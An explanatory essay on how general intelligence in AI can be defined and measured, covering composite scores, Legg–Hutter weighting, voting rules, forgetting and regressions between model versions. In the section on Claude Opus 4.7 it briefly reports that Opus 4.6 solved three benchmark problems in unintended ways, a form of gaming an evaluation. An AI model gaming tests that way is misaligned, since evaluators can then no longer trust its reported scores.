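In December 2025, Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued in public about whether any intelligence is general. LeCun, a Turing Award winner, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that humans only seem general to themselves. Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes both men.

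LeCun's example was chess. He thinks people are terrible at it because they lack the memory to search through enough moves. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, argues that the former world champion Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, because programmers can now build a much stronger player without great difficulty. It also argues that people don't notice how specialized they are because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

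Goldfeder and colleagues are right that people can represent only an "infinitesimal fraction" of possible functions, as a counting argument shows. A rule that gives a yes-or-no answer for every possible combination of 100 yes-or-no facts has to cover about 10³⁰ combinations. Most such rules have no pattern that would allow a description shorter than the full list of answers, so storing one would take about 10³⁰ bits, far more than any brain or computer can hold.

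Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialize to some extent in the problems it learns from. But he claimed that brains and AI foundation models are approximate Turing machines, so in principle they could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. A Turing machine is an idealized computer that can run any program. He also found it remarkable that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess and build a 747.

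The best argument for his side is that the problems people can't handle are mostly patternless, and nobody needs to solve them. A person can learn medicine, plumbing or a new language with the same brain, a kind of generality that a chess program lacks. Theorem 18 and the no-free-lunch theorem can't explain this difference, because they apply to people, chess programs and thermostats alike. If an agent were specialized whenever it failed to do well in some environment, every agent would be specialized, and calling people specialized wouldn't distinguish them from other agents.

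But "anything computable" is too strong, even with unlimited time and memory. Take any program that predicts the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s. A second program can run the first and always output the opposite of its prediction. The resulting sequence is computable, but the first program gets every digit wrong, however long it trains. So a system that can run any program may still be unable to learn which one it needs. One-chance machines are also a problem, because the agent gets data only after making its one important decision. Hassabis's claim is more plausible for environments that have discoverable patterns and let the agent recover from mistakes.

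Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people are neither universal nor general in Hassabis's sense, since real brains have limited time, memory and attention. This fairly answers a claim about unlimited resources, but they go too far when they use the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that true generality is unattainable. The theorem implies that no single method is best for every problem, but an agent can be good at a very wide range of things without being the best at all of them. The theorem's result that all methods perform equally well on average also depends on a particular kind of problem set, which real tasks are unlikely to form.

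Their second argument is that an agent with finite energy would have almost none to spend on each of infinitely many tasks. This assumes that each task needs its own share. But a child who learns column addition can then add any two numbers, so one lesson covers infinitely many sums. The argument is stronger when tasks have less in common, and how much they have in common is an empirical question.

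Goldfeder and colleagues also reject Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as unfeasible, because no finite system could be strong in every computable environment. But Legg and Hutter proposed a measure, which can be valid and useful even if agents score low on it and none reaches the maximum.

In place of artificial general intelligence, Goldfeder and colleagues propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could adapt to exceed people at any task people can do and could also learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns. Although they argue against generality, their proposal requires the system to strictly dominate people on every human task after training. This is consistent with the theorems because the list of tasks is restricted and the system may specialize separately for each one. They don't settle which tasks beyond human ones count,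 because they include only those with "utility" and leave others to define it.

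## Combining the dimensions into one number

Dominance often can't tell us which of two agents is better. Over all computable environments it never occurs, and even on ten benchmarks, two randomly chosen AI models would be incomparable about 60% of the time. Someone who has to buy one system or wants to graph progress may need an answer anyway. A composite score, which is a single number computed from a profile by a stated rule, makes every pair comparable, but someone has to choose the rule. On Epoch AI's index, for example, Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.7, though their uncertainty ranges overlap almost completely, so the order could easily be wrong.

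### Averages, products and minimums

Suppose agent A scores 90 and 40 on two dimensions, and agent B scores 60 on both. Neither dominates the other, and three common rules for combining the scores rank the agents in three different ways.

| Rule | A | B | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 65 | 60 | A is ahead |
| Geometric mean (the square root of the product) | 60 | 60 | Tie |
| Minimum | 40 | 60 | B is ahead |

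The rules differ in how much a strength can make up for a weakness, and the right one depends on how the abilities work together. The average makes sense if the agent does two separate jobs and the results add up. The product makes sense if the scores are percentage chances of success at two independent steps of one job. A then finishes the job 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of the time and B finishes it 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time, so they tie. The minimum makes sense if the weaker ability limits the result.

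*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* treats these rules as members of one family, the generalized means. For n scores and an exponent p, the generalized mean is

((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

At p = 1 this is the plain average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and as p goes to negative infinity it approaches the minimum. In the example, A scores higher than B for every p above 0 and lower for every p below 0.

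The weights also have to be chosen. If the first dimension has weight w and the second has 1 − w, A's score is 90w + 40(1 − w), or 40 + 50w. B's score is 60 whatever the weights are, so A is ahead only if w is greater than 0.4.

Even with equal weights, the ranking by plain average depends on the units. If the tester marks the second dimension out of 1,000 instead of 100, the profiles become (90, 400) and (60, 600), and B wins by 330 to 245. The geometric mean is still a tie, because multiplying both agents' scores on one dimension by ten can't change which product is larger. But the geometric mean depends on where zero is. If guessing earns 20 points on each test and the tester subtracts them, the profiles become (70, 20) and (40, 40), and B has the higher geometric mean, 40 to about 37.

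### Ranking with a range of weights

Some comparisons come out the same whatever the weights are. X is at least as good as Y on every dimension if and only if every set of non-negative weights gives X at least as high a total as Y.

- Suppose xᵢ ≥ yᵢ for every dimension i. The difference between the totals is Σwᵢ(xᵢ − yᵢ). Neither the weights nor the differences are negative, so the sum can't be negative either.
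- Suppose every set of weights gives X at least as high a total. One such set puts a weight of 1 on dimension i and 0 on all the others, which makes the totals xᵢ and yᵢ. So xᵢ ≥ yᵢ, and the same argument works for each dimension in turn.

Comparing agents by dominance therefore requires no judgment about the weights, while a complete ranking requires an exact set of them. Most people can't say exactly how much each ability matters, but they can rule out extreme weights. We can then rank X above Y only if X has the higher total under every set of weights they consider reasonable.

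If the weight on the first dimension is known only to lie between 0.5 and 0.7, A ranks above B, because A leads by 65 to 60 at 0.5 and by 75 to 60 at 0.7. If the range is 0.3 to 0.6, the two stay unranked, because B leads by 60 to 55 at 0.3 and A leads by 70 to 60 at 0.6. Checking the ends of the range is enough because the gap between the totals changes linearly with the weight.

The same method can rank real systems that are incomparable. On the three coding benchmarks that Artificial Analysis used, GPT-6 Astra was 19 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench, 8 ahead on SWE-Atlas-QnA and 4 behind on DeepSWE. Astra has the higher total as long as DeepSWE gets less than two thirds of the weight, even if all the remaining weight goes to SWE-Atlas-QnA, where Astra's lead is smaller. So people who disagree about the weights can still agree that Astra is ahead on these tests, as long as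 they all give DeepSWE less than two thirds.

### The Legg–Hutter formula

Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence is a composite score over infinitely many environments. In the notation used above for policies and values, it is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) V(π, ν)

- Υ(π) (upsilon) is the intelligence of an agent with policy π.
- Σ means adding up over every computable environment ν.
- V(π, ν) is the agent's value in that environment, a number from 0 to 1.
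- K(ν) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
- 2^(−K(ν)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.

An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. Raising an agent's score by 0.001 in the simpler environment adds about as much to its total as going from complete failure to complete success in the more complex one. AIXI, which maximizes this kind of weighted total, gets the highest possible total. No agent's total is exactly 0 or 1, because the list includes an environment that gives a reward of 1 forever and another that gives 0 forever, whatever the agent does.

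The length of a program depends on the language. A chess environment needs a short program in a language with a built-in chess command and a much longer one in a language without it. Theorists treat the choice of language as a choice of reference machine, the universal computer that runs the programs. Changing the machine changes every program length by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two machines. A shift of 30 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of a billion. For a system that only predicts a sequence, changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of mistakes, but an agent that acts may never recover from an early mistake.

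Leike and Hutter prove that the choice of machine can overturn the ranking almost completely. In their Corollary 14, AIXI stays the same while the machine that defines the intelligence measure changes. Suppose AIXI's first action is to press left. We can choose a machine that gives 99% of the weight to an environment where the reward is 0 forever after that action and 1 forever after any other first action. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while an agent that starts by pressing right scores at least 0.99.

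Corollary 13 keeps the measure fixed and changes the machine that AIXI uses to judge which environments are likely. Leike and Hutter choose one that gives AIXI a "dogmatic prior", a strong initial belief that departing from a particular policy will bring a reward of 0 forever. As long as AIXI expects more than a tiny reward from the policy, it sticks to it and never discovers that the belief is false. If the policy is terrible, AIXI's score comes arbitrarily close to the lowest possible.

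According to Corollary 15, any computable policy, even one that does nothing, can come arbitrarily close to the highest possible score for some choice of machine. The proof gives most of the weight to an environment that punishes any departure from the chosen policy, so no other policy can score much higher.

These machines can be criticised as contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural, but it is hard to say what a natural machine would be. One proposal is to allow only machines that need short programs to translate to and from a standard machine. This doesn't exclude every dogmatic prior. If AIXI abandons its dogma only when it expects a reward below 0.001, the machine that produces this dogma needs only 10 extra bits to run the standard one. The translation in the other direction is also fairly short if the favoured policy is simple. Someone would also have to choose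 the standard machine first. Leike and Hutter describe an attempt by Markus Müller to derive natural machines mathematically, which failed because the probability distribution he was looking for doesn't exist.

The corollaries prove that bad machines exist. They don't show that switching between ordinary programming languages would change whether a person scores higher than a thermostat, and it would be surprising if it did. But the closer two agents are, the more the choice of machine could matter, and no program can calculate K(ν) for every environment to check whether it does. The formula replaces an explicit choice of weights with a choice of machine, which is less visible but no easier to justify.

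### Elections among environments

We could try to avoid weights by counting how many environments favour each agent. But majority voting has a well-known flaw, which these invented scores illustrate.

| Environment | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

P beats Q in two of the three environments, Q beats R in two, and R beats P in two. Majority rule therefore makes P more intelligent than Q, Q more intelligent than R, and R more intelligent than P, so it cannot rank the three agents.

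Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, looked for a voting rule that works. In his elections, the environments vote on three possible verdicts: A is more intelligent, B is more intelligent, or they are equal. An environment's favourite verdict depends on which agent earns more reward there. He wanted the rule to satisfy two conditions:

- **Unanimity.** If every environment prefers one verdict to another, so does the overall result.
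- **Independence.** The overall order of two verdicts depends only on how each environment orders those two.

Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about elections from economics, shows that with finitely many voters and at least three candidates, only a dictatorship satisfies both conditions and always produces a consistent ranking. Here, a dictatorship means that one environment decides every comparison between agents. Alexander explains why that would be a poor test of intelligence. For any agent, there is another that ignores everything it observes and gets the same score by replaying the first agent's moves from that environment, as a student could by memorizing the answers to a known exam.

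Alexander admits that the theorem may not strictly apply. Arrow assumed that voters can hold any combination of preferences, whereas an environment's votes in different elections are linked because they all come from the same rewards. Alexander doubts that anyone could exploit this loophole. The theorem doesn't cover weighted averages, because they use the size of each score and not just the order. But setting the weights requires knowing how much a point in one environment is worth in another.

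With infinitely many environments, Arrow's conclusion no longer holds. Kirman and Sondermann showed in 1972 that every rule satisfying the two conditions corresponds to an ultrafilter, which is a list of winning sets of voters. The list has to obey four rules:

- The empty set doesn't win.
- A winning set still wins if more environments join it.
- If two sets win, the set of environments they have in common also wins.
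- For any set, either it wins or all the other environments together win.

A is more intelligent than B if the environments where A earns more form a winning set. Any two agents can be compared this way, because exactly one of three sets is a winning set: the environments where A earns more, those where B earns more and those where they tie. The comparison is also transitive. If A earns more than B on one winning set and B earns more than C on another, then A earns more than C wherever the two sets overlap, and the overlap is also a winning set.

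Under the same rules, a finite list of environments must have a dictator. With finitely many winning sets, the overlap of all of them is itself a winning set, so it contains at least one environment, e. Every winning set includes e, so the other environments can't win together, and e must win alone. An infinite list may have no dictator, because mathematicians have proved that ultrafilters without one, called free ultrafilters, exist.

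Free ultrafilters have serious drawbacks. Nobody can write one down, because the proofs that they exist don't construct an example. The size of a win also doesn't affect the comparison, so winning by 10,000 points of reward counts no more than winning by 0.00001. Alexander defends this by pointing out that multiplying all of an environment's rewards by 10,000 leaves it essentially the same environment.

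Another drawback is that no finite set of environments can change which agent counts as more intelligent. If no single environment is a winning set by itself, then for each environment, all the others together form one. By the overlap rule, the environments left after removing any finite number also form a winning set. So A could do better than B on every test anyone ever runs, and B could still count as more intelligent. The Legg–Hutter measure has nearly the opposite problem. Alexander objects that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with programs of 100 bits or fewer, although almost all environments need longer programs. The exact cut-off depends on the machine.

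Accepting these drawbacks lets Alexander prove theorems about how intelligence combines. For example, if a team hands control to one member when the first observation is an even number and to the other when it is odd, he proves that replacing both members with more intelligent ones always makes the team more intelligent. This may not hold if intelligence is measured by average performance. Suppose A averages 0.4 in even environments and 0.9 in odd ones, B averages 0.9 and 0.4, and two weaker agents average 0.5 in both. A and B each average 0.65 overall, but a team that uses A for even environments and B for odd ones averages 0.4 in both, while a team of the two weaker agents averages 0.5.

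The theorem holds because either the even environments or the odd ones decide every verdict, and the other half has no influence. This makes the method less attractive. An agent that excels in every even environment and fails in every odd one counts as either excellent or hopeless, depending on the ultrafilter. Alexander accepts that different ultrafilters can give different verdicts and thinks they might represent different types of intelligence. If so, voting still requires us to decide which environments matter.

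### The 2025 definition of AGI

Hendrycks and colleagues weight each of their ten abilities at 10% to reward breadth. They acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable and that the total could mislead. An AI with perfect scores on nine abilities and 0 on storing long-term memories would get 90% despite what they call a form of "amnesia". They therefore recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total. They also compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power, which seems a better argument for using something like the lowest score than for using an average.

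Critics have made the same complaint. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, notes that a system that scores 90% on speed gets 9 points even if it can't retain anything new, and doubts that such a system is generally intelligent. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory of human abilities but gives half the weight to sensing and movement, which Hendrycks and colleagues mostly leave out. On that scale, a system with full marks in every cognitive domain and none for sensing and movement would score 0.5 out of 1.

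We can calculate how much such choices matter for the two models that Hendrycks and colleagues scored. In the second row of this table, each ability can have any weight from 5% to 15%, as long as the weights add up to 100%.

| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 27 | 57 |
| Any weights from 5% to 15% | 15.5 to 38.5 | 43.5 to 70.5 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 |
| Average over generalized means from p = −1 to p = 1 | 7 | 24 |

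None of the rules puts GPT-4 ahead, and no sensible rule could, because GPT-5 scores at least as high on all ten abilities and higher on some. But the size of the improvement depends heavily on the rule. GPT-5's score is about twice GPT-4's with equal weights and more than three times as high in the last row, but the two are tied when the rule takes the minimum.

The last row is the measure that *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* recommends, calculated from a total of 58 for GPT-5 instead of the published 57. It avoids choosing a single value of p, but someone still has to choose the range. Zeros are also a problem, because a single zero makes the geometric mean zero. The paper therefore replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16. Replacing its zero for memory storage with 1 point out of 100 would raise that to 39, so the arbitrary replacement for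 zero affects the result more than most of the abilities do.

To support its measure, the paper notes that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of abstract puzzles, and that 24% is closer to those scores than 58% is. This is weak evidence, because the score on any benchmark depends on how hard its designers made the questions.

In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* also takes its scores for a frontier model from their original table. Their definition is a list of tasks that people can grade by hand, so anyone could score a newer model, though different graders might get different totals.

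### Does a point always mean the same amount?

AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* describes GPT-5 as "roughly halfway to AGI". That makes sense as a statement about points on the scale, but applying it to capability assumes that the points GPT-5 has represent as much ability as those it lacks. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no existing measure of AI supports claims of this kind. A good scale would have equal units, so that each additional point meant the same amount of improvement, just as each additional degree Celsius means the same amount of warming. Calling one system "twice as capable" as another would also require a true zero.

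Lewis distinguishes the connection between a score and what the test measures from the connection between what the test measures and what people care about. Both connections can be loose and still support a claim about order. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4. But we can't conclude from the scores that they are 50% better, because that would require both connections to be almost exact.

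Elo ratings have meaningful units, since a given gap always corresponds to the same odds of winning. In chess, the odds of winning are close to what people mean by being good at the game, but this isn't true in other fields. Lewis gives the example of a model that beats another 99.9% of the time on a coding benchmark but isn't a thousand times better at coding.

The units of the Epoch index depend on the assumed shape of the curve that connects capability to benchmark scores. In the earlier invented example, the S-shaped curve made the steps from model P to Q and from Q to R equal. If we replace it with a straight line of the same slope on both benchmarks, the steps are proportional to the score gaps of 38 and 46 points, so the second is about a fifth larger. We may not be able to tell from the data which curve is right. Lewis cites a comparison from the paper behind the index in which an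 S-shaped curve and a straight line cut off at the ends fitted about equally well, with one explaining 86.4% of the variance and the other 86.8%.

He is most critical of claims based on time horizons. METR, an organisation that measures how well AI systems handle long tasks, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task that it completes half the time, measured by how long people take. Lewis gives figures of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to time horizon, this one update would be a bigger advance than everything in the history of AI up to Opus 4.5. (For tasks completed 80% of the time, the update would be about 40% as large as everything before it.)

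Time horizons curve steeply upwards over time, while the Epoch index rises in a nearly straight line. Lewis thinks the two graphs show the same progress on different scales. In METR's tests, each doubling of the time horizon corresponds to a rise of about 6 percentage points in the share of tasks a model completes. He suggests that time horizons curve because people may take many times longer on a task that is only somewhat harder. A child, an average adult and a doctoral student might differ enormously in how long they need for the same maths problem, without differing by the same factor in ability.

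Both measures also appear to speed up in 2024. Lewis argues a change in the tests could explain this, because many new benchmarks from that time focused on reasoning and coding and separated models more sharply than older ones. He calls his evidence far from conclusive. The same pattern could appear if AI progress really had accelerated and the index had measured it correctly.

This argument doesn't affect dominance, which depends only on order, but it does affect composite scores, because an average treats a 30-point lead on one dimension as worth more than a 20-point lead on another. Averaging coarse grades raises the same problem. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* gives each domain 0, 0.5 or 1, and averaging those numbers assumes that the first half-point represents as much ability as the second.

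Lewis concedes several points to defenders of these scales. IQ hasn't been proven to have equal units either, yet it predicts academic achievement and job performance reasonably well. Standard statistical methods usually give sensible results even when a scale is somewhat stretched or squeezed. The Epoch index also correlates at about 0.97 with a simple ranking of the same models, so a different choice of curve would rarely change the broad picture. People can sometimes compare the sizes of gaps without having a scale. For example, most would agree that the gap in democracy between the United States and North Korea is larger than the one between Iceland and the United States.

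One commenter replied that even temperature was hard to measure, since different kinds of thermometer agree only at the points where people have calibrated them to agree. The commenter argued that engineers deal with this by choosing an outcome they care about and building a model that predicts it from what they can measure, and that AI researchers can do the same. Lewis also discusses thermometers, and thinks a theory of intelligence might one day do for AI what thermodynamics did for temperature. He expects this to be harder because measures of AI differ in the basic shape of their curves, while thermometers disagree only slightly.

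The best justification for a composite score seems to be that it predicts an outcome. An employer could record how well several AI systems did a year of real work, then find the weights on their benchmark scores that best predict those results. The weights would be estimates that the employer could correct with new data, and the total could be in units such as hours saved. But the weights would apply only to that outcome. A hospital and a games studio would probably need different weights, and could rank the same two systems in opposite orders without either being wrong.

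Lewis thinks economic measures are the least bad summary of AI progress, because money has clear units and people already care about it. But trends measured in money can still be unreliable. Another commenter pointed out that, if extrapolated, Anthropic's revenue would equal the rest of the world's economic output in about three years.

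## Whether improving one ability costs another

A composite score can rise while some of the abilities it measures decline. The cause of these losses determines how avoidable they are.

Some losses come from a fixed budget. A student with ten hours to revise for two exams can spend more time on one only by spending less on the other. With five extra hours, the student could raise both marks. *Beyond Comorbidity* gives the example of plants, which can put limited resources into many small seeds or into fewer large ones that are each more likely to survive.

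Other losses come from interference, in which new learning overwrites old. A tennis player who takes up squash may start using the squash wrist action in her tennis strokes. More resources help only if the learner uses them to protect the old skill, for instance by continuing to practise it.

The same feature of a design can also help in one setting and hurt in another. Harder bones resist crushing better but are more brittle. A more sensitive smoke alarm detects more fires but also goes off more often when someone burns toast. Adding a second identical alarm wouldn't help, but adding a sensor that could tell a fire from burnt toast would. More resources therefore remove this conflict only if they provide information that lets the agent behave differently in the two settings. If nothing distinguishes the settings before the agent has to act, as with the machines behind Theorem 18, no amount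 of resources will help.

### Catastrophic forgetting

A neural network stores what it has learned in one shared set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training on new examples changes the weights and can ruin older skills that depended on them. Researchers call a sharp decline in those skills catastrophic forgetting. In language models, it appears as a loss of general knowledge and reasoning after training on a narrow set of data, according to *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025).

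A model with only two weights, a and b, can show how this happens. Its output for inputs x and y is ax + by. Both weights start at 1, so the model correctly answers 2 when x and y are both 1. A developer then trains it to answer 3 when x is 1 and y is 0. Because y is 0, b has no effect on the new answer, so training leaves b alone and raises a to 3. This changes the model's answer to the old question from 2 to 4. Weights of 3 and −1 would have answered both questions correctly, so the model lost the old answer because the developer trained it on the new example alone, rather than because it couldn't do both.

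There are four main families of remedies:

- Replay mixes old examples into the new training. In the example, training on both questions leads to the weights 3 and −1.
- Regularization penalizes changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. A strong penalty also makes it harder to learn the new task.
- Gradient-based methods restrict training to changes that leave the old answers alone. Raising a and lowering b by the same amount keeps the old answer at 2, and once each has moved by 2, the new answer is right as well.
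- Architecture-based methods add new weights for the new task and freeze the old ones. The system then has to work out which weights to use for each question.

Replay requires examples from the model's earlier training, which a company adapting someone else's model often doesn't have. *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning* addresses this by having the model generate substitutes.

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, measured how much language models forget in practice. They compared models before and after further training in almost 30 cases, using 12 public benchmarks. They tracked individual questions, because remembering one president doesn't make up for forgetting another. They also subtracted the changes that guessing would produce. If two models answer yes-or-no questions at random, the first will be right and the second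 wrong on about a quarter of them, which would look like forgetting even though neither model knew the answers.

Forgetting was mostly low to moderate. When developers trained a model to reason without first training it to follow instructions, it usually improved a lot at mathematics and logic, while its losses were mainly in general knowledge and questions about culture. Larger models mostly forgot less. Earlier research had reported worse results. Harmon and colleagues cite one study that found a fall of about 10% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and more forgetting in larger models. They attribute the contrast to differences between experiments on forgetting and the way developers train models in practice. The range of training data seems to matter, since models trained on a broad mixture did better than models trained narrowly on code, as we would expect if a broad mixture acts as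 a kind of replay.

Some of the apparent forgetting was a failure to express knowledge. Coding models sometimes put the answer to a factual question inside code, and others gave a number when the test required a letter. This is still a loss for anyone who wants a usable answer, but better prompting can sometimes reverse it. Harmon and colleagues also tried merging, which averages the weights of the earlier and later models. For two of the three models, even a small share of the earlier weights made performance worse.

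### Negative flips

An updated model can score higher than its predecessor and still get questions wrong that the old model got right. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls these negative flips and measures them as a share of all test questions. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) measures them as a share of the questions the old model got right, which gives higher figures. It compares five pairs of successive open models, all fairly small, on six benchmarks.

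| Update | Benchmark | Change in accuracy (points) | Old correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | MMLU-Pro (academic questions) | −0.6 | 29.1% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | MATH (competition problems) | +23.6 | 20.0% |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | MATH | +1.8 | 55.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | GSM8K (school arithmetic) | +3.1 | 2.6% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | HumanEval (programming) | +18.3 | 25.4% |

Accuracy rose in 29 of the 30 combinations of update and benchmark, but all 30 had negative flips, which are questions the model answered correctly before the update and incorrectly after it. If we treated each question as a separate dimension, none of these updates would be a Pareto improvement on any of the six benchmarks.

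Many of the flips on MMLU-Pro probably come from lucky guesses by Llama 3 that Llama 3.1 didn't repeat. Llama 3 answered 951 of the 3,000 questions correctly, or 32%, and most questions have ten options. If it picked at random on every question it couldn't solve, it should have got about one right for every nine it got wrong, or about 228 in total. If Llama 3.1 could solve exactly the same questions and picked at random on the rest, it would miss nine tenths of those 228, or about 205. Sheng and Lu counted 277 flips, so guessing could explain up to about three quarters of them.

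A low flip rate can also mislead, because a model that is wrong on only 5% of questions can't have a flip rate above 5%. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) therefore divides the number of flips by the number of errors the new model makes. If flips account for 2 of those 5 percentage points, the old model avoided 40% of the new model's errors.

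Flips occur because ordinary training minimizes the average error. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) points out that this goal doesn't constrain the result on any particular question. Most remedies add such a constraint. In distillation, the new model learns to match both the old model's outputs and the correct answers. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes a stricter version by Xie and colleagues, who set a maximum flip rate and look for the best model within it. In practice, they relax the limit into a distillation penalty. Ensembles also reduce flips, because averaging several models cancels some of the accidental differences between training runs.

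*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) studies image classifiers. A classifier's margin is the gap between its score for the correct label and its highest score for any other label. Learning new categories can shrink the margins for old ones until a slight shift changes the answer, so the method is designed to preserve those margins.

These remedies work best when the update changes little. *MUSCLE* (2024) adds a small set of extra weights to a language model and trains them for compatibility with the old version. On one task where Llama 1 and Llama 2 both scored about 73%, the method reduced flips by 41%. On another task, where updating Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 had raised accuracy by eight points, flips rose slightly, from 3.1% to 3.3%.

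### What Claude Opus 4.7 lost

A model's average score on a whole benchmark can fall too. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was much better than Opus 4.6 at programming and using a computer, but worse at several kinds of search. longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* lists the scores from Anthropic's technical report on the model.

| Benchmark | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (software engineering) | 53.4% | 64.3% |
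| ScreenSpot-Pro (finding items on a screen) | 69.0% | 79.5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract puzzles) | 93.0% | 92.0% |
| DeepSearchQA (research questions) | 91.3% | 89.1% |
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 83.7% | 79.3% |
| MRCR v2, 256,000 tokens | 91.9% | 59.2% |
| MRCR v2, 1 million tokens | 78.3% | 32.2% |

The one-point fall on ARC-AGI-1 could easily be measurement error. The falls on MRCR v2 are far too large for that. This benchmark hides eight very similar items in a long text and asks for a particular one. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

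Opus 4.7's lower score on this task may come from a smaller reasoning budget rather than a loss of ability. *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* reports that, according to Anthropic, Opus 4.6 does better on the task when it can use up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning. In *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, thezvi's understanding is that Opus 4.7 doesn't support such a large budget in the same way. If the smaller budget caused the loss, Anthropic could reverse it by allowing more computation. Computation also affects BrowseComp scores. According to the system card, Opus 4.6 benefits more from extra computation and reached its higher score with a limit of 10 million tokens, so a lower limit might have narrowed or reversed the gap.

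Anthropic also lowered the older model's score, from 83.97% to 83.73%, after finding three more problems that the model had solved in unintended ways. This 0.24-point correction is much smaller than the 4.4-point fall.

These results also depend on what counts as one ability. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Opus 4.7*, describes the model as better at keeping notes in files and using them in later sessions. A tester who combined note-keeping and long-text retrieval into a single "memory" score could report a gain or a loss, depending on how much weight each received.

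Outside testers can find losses that a developer's own report doesn't show, as Artificial Analysis did with GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE. Developers also choose which benchmark results to publish, so their reports probably understate losses. But a newer model's lower score isn't always evidence of a loss. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 calls it an upgrade to Opus 4.8 and says it is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, an existing model that it wasn't meant to replace.

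### Trade-offs in people and animals

In 2011, the psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig asked why humans haven't already evolved better memory if it is always an advantage. Researchers had improved memory in mice with a simple genetic change, yet Hills and Hertwig knew of no wild population with that change. They argued that evolution had balanced the benefits of such traits against their drawbacks. A wider pelvis, for example, would make childbirth safer but walking less efficient.

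Increasing a useful trait can do harm if a person ends up with too much of it. Suppose that t seconds on an activity yield a total benefit of 1 − e^(−0.6t), and that switching to another activity takes 5 seconds. The benefit per second, including switching time, is highest when the person stays for about 2.9 seconds. Someone who stays for 10 seconds gets about a third less benefit per second. A drug that lengthens attention would help a person who switches too soon but harm one who already switches at the right time.

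Drug studies fit this pattern. In one that Hills and Hertwig cite, modafinil, which promotes wakefulness, improved performance only among people with lower IQs. In another, amphetamines improved the scores of low performers on a word-association task and reduced those of high performers. Chance can produce a similar pattern, because people who score unusually low on one day tend to score higher on the next. Both studies also compare a drug's effects on different people doing the same task, so they don't show that improving one ability worsens another.

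Hills and Hertwig rely on other evidence for that. The Russian mnemonist Shereshevskii had an apparently limitless memory but found faces hard to recognize, because he noticed every change of expression. People with a large working memory do better on many tests but are more likely to miss their own name in a conversation they are ignoring. The first example is a single case. The second looks like one strength that becomes a weakness in a different setting, since shutting out other conversations helps only when they don't matter.

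In some proposed trade-offs, the loss falls on a different agent from the one that gains. *Genomic trade-offs* considers whether autism and schizophrenia are side effects of the genetic changes that produced the human brain. Its model is sickle cell disease, where one copy of a gene variant protects against malaria and two copies cause the disease. Because the people who benefit aren't the ones who are harmed, a trade-off of this kind wouldn't prevent one person from being better than another at everything.

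*Homo sapiens, industrialisation and the environmental mismatch hypothesis* reports that cognitive ability correlates positively with physical health, longevity and income. This is evidence against a simple trade-off between intelligence and health, which would make their correlation negative. But a positive correlation between people is compatible with a trade-off within each person. For example, faster typists can also be more accurate than slower ones, even though each typist makes more errors when typing faster.

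*Understanding the Effects of Transcranial Electrical Stimulation in Numerical Cognition* describes an experiment in which adults learned to treat invented symbols as numbers while receiving a weak electric current through the scalp. Over six days, one arrangement of the electrodes produced better results than the reverse arrangement or a sham treatment, and the advantage remained six months later. This advantage was on the symbols the participants had practised, and only tests of other abilities could show whether those abilities had declined.

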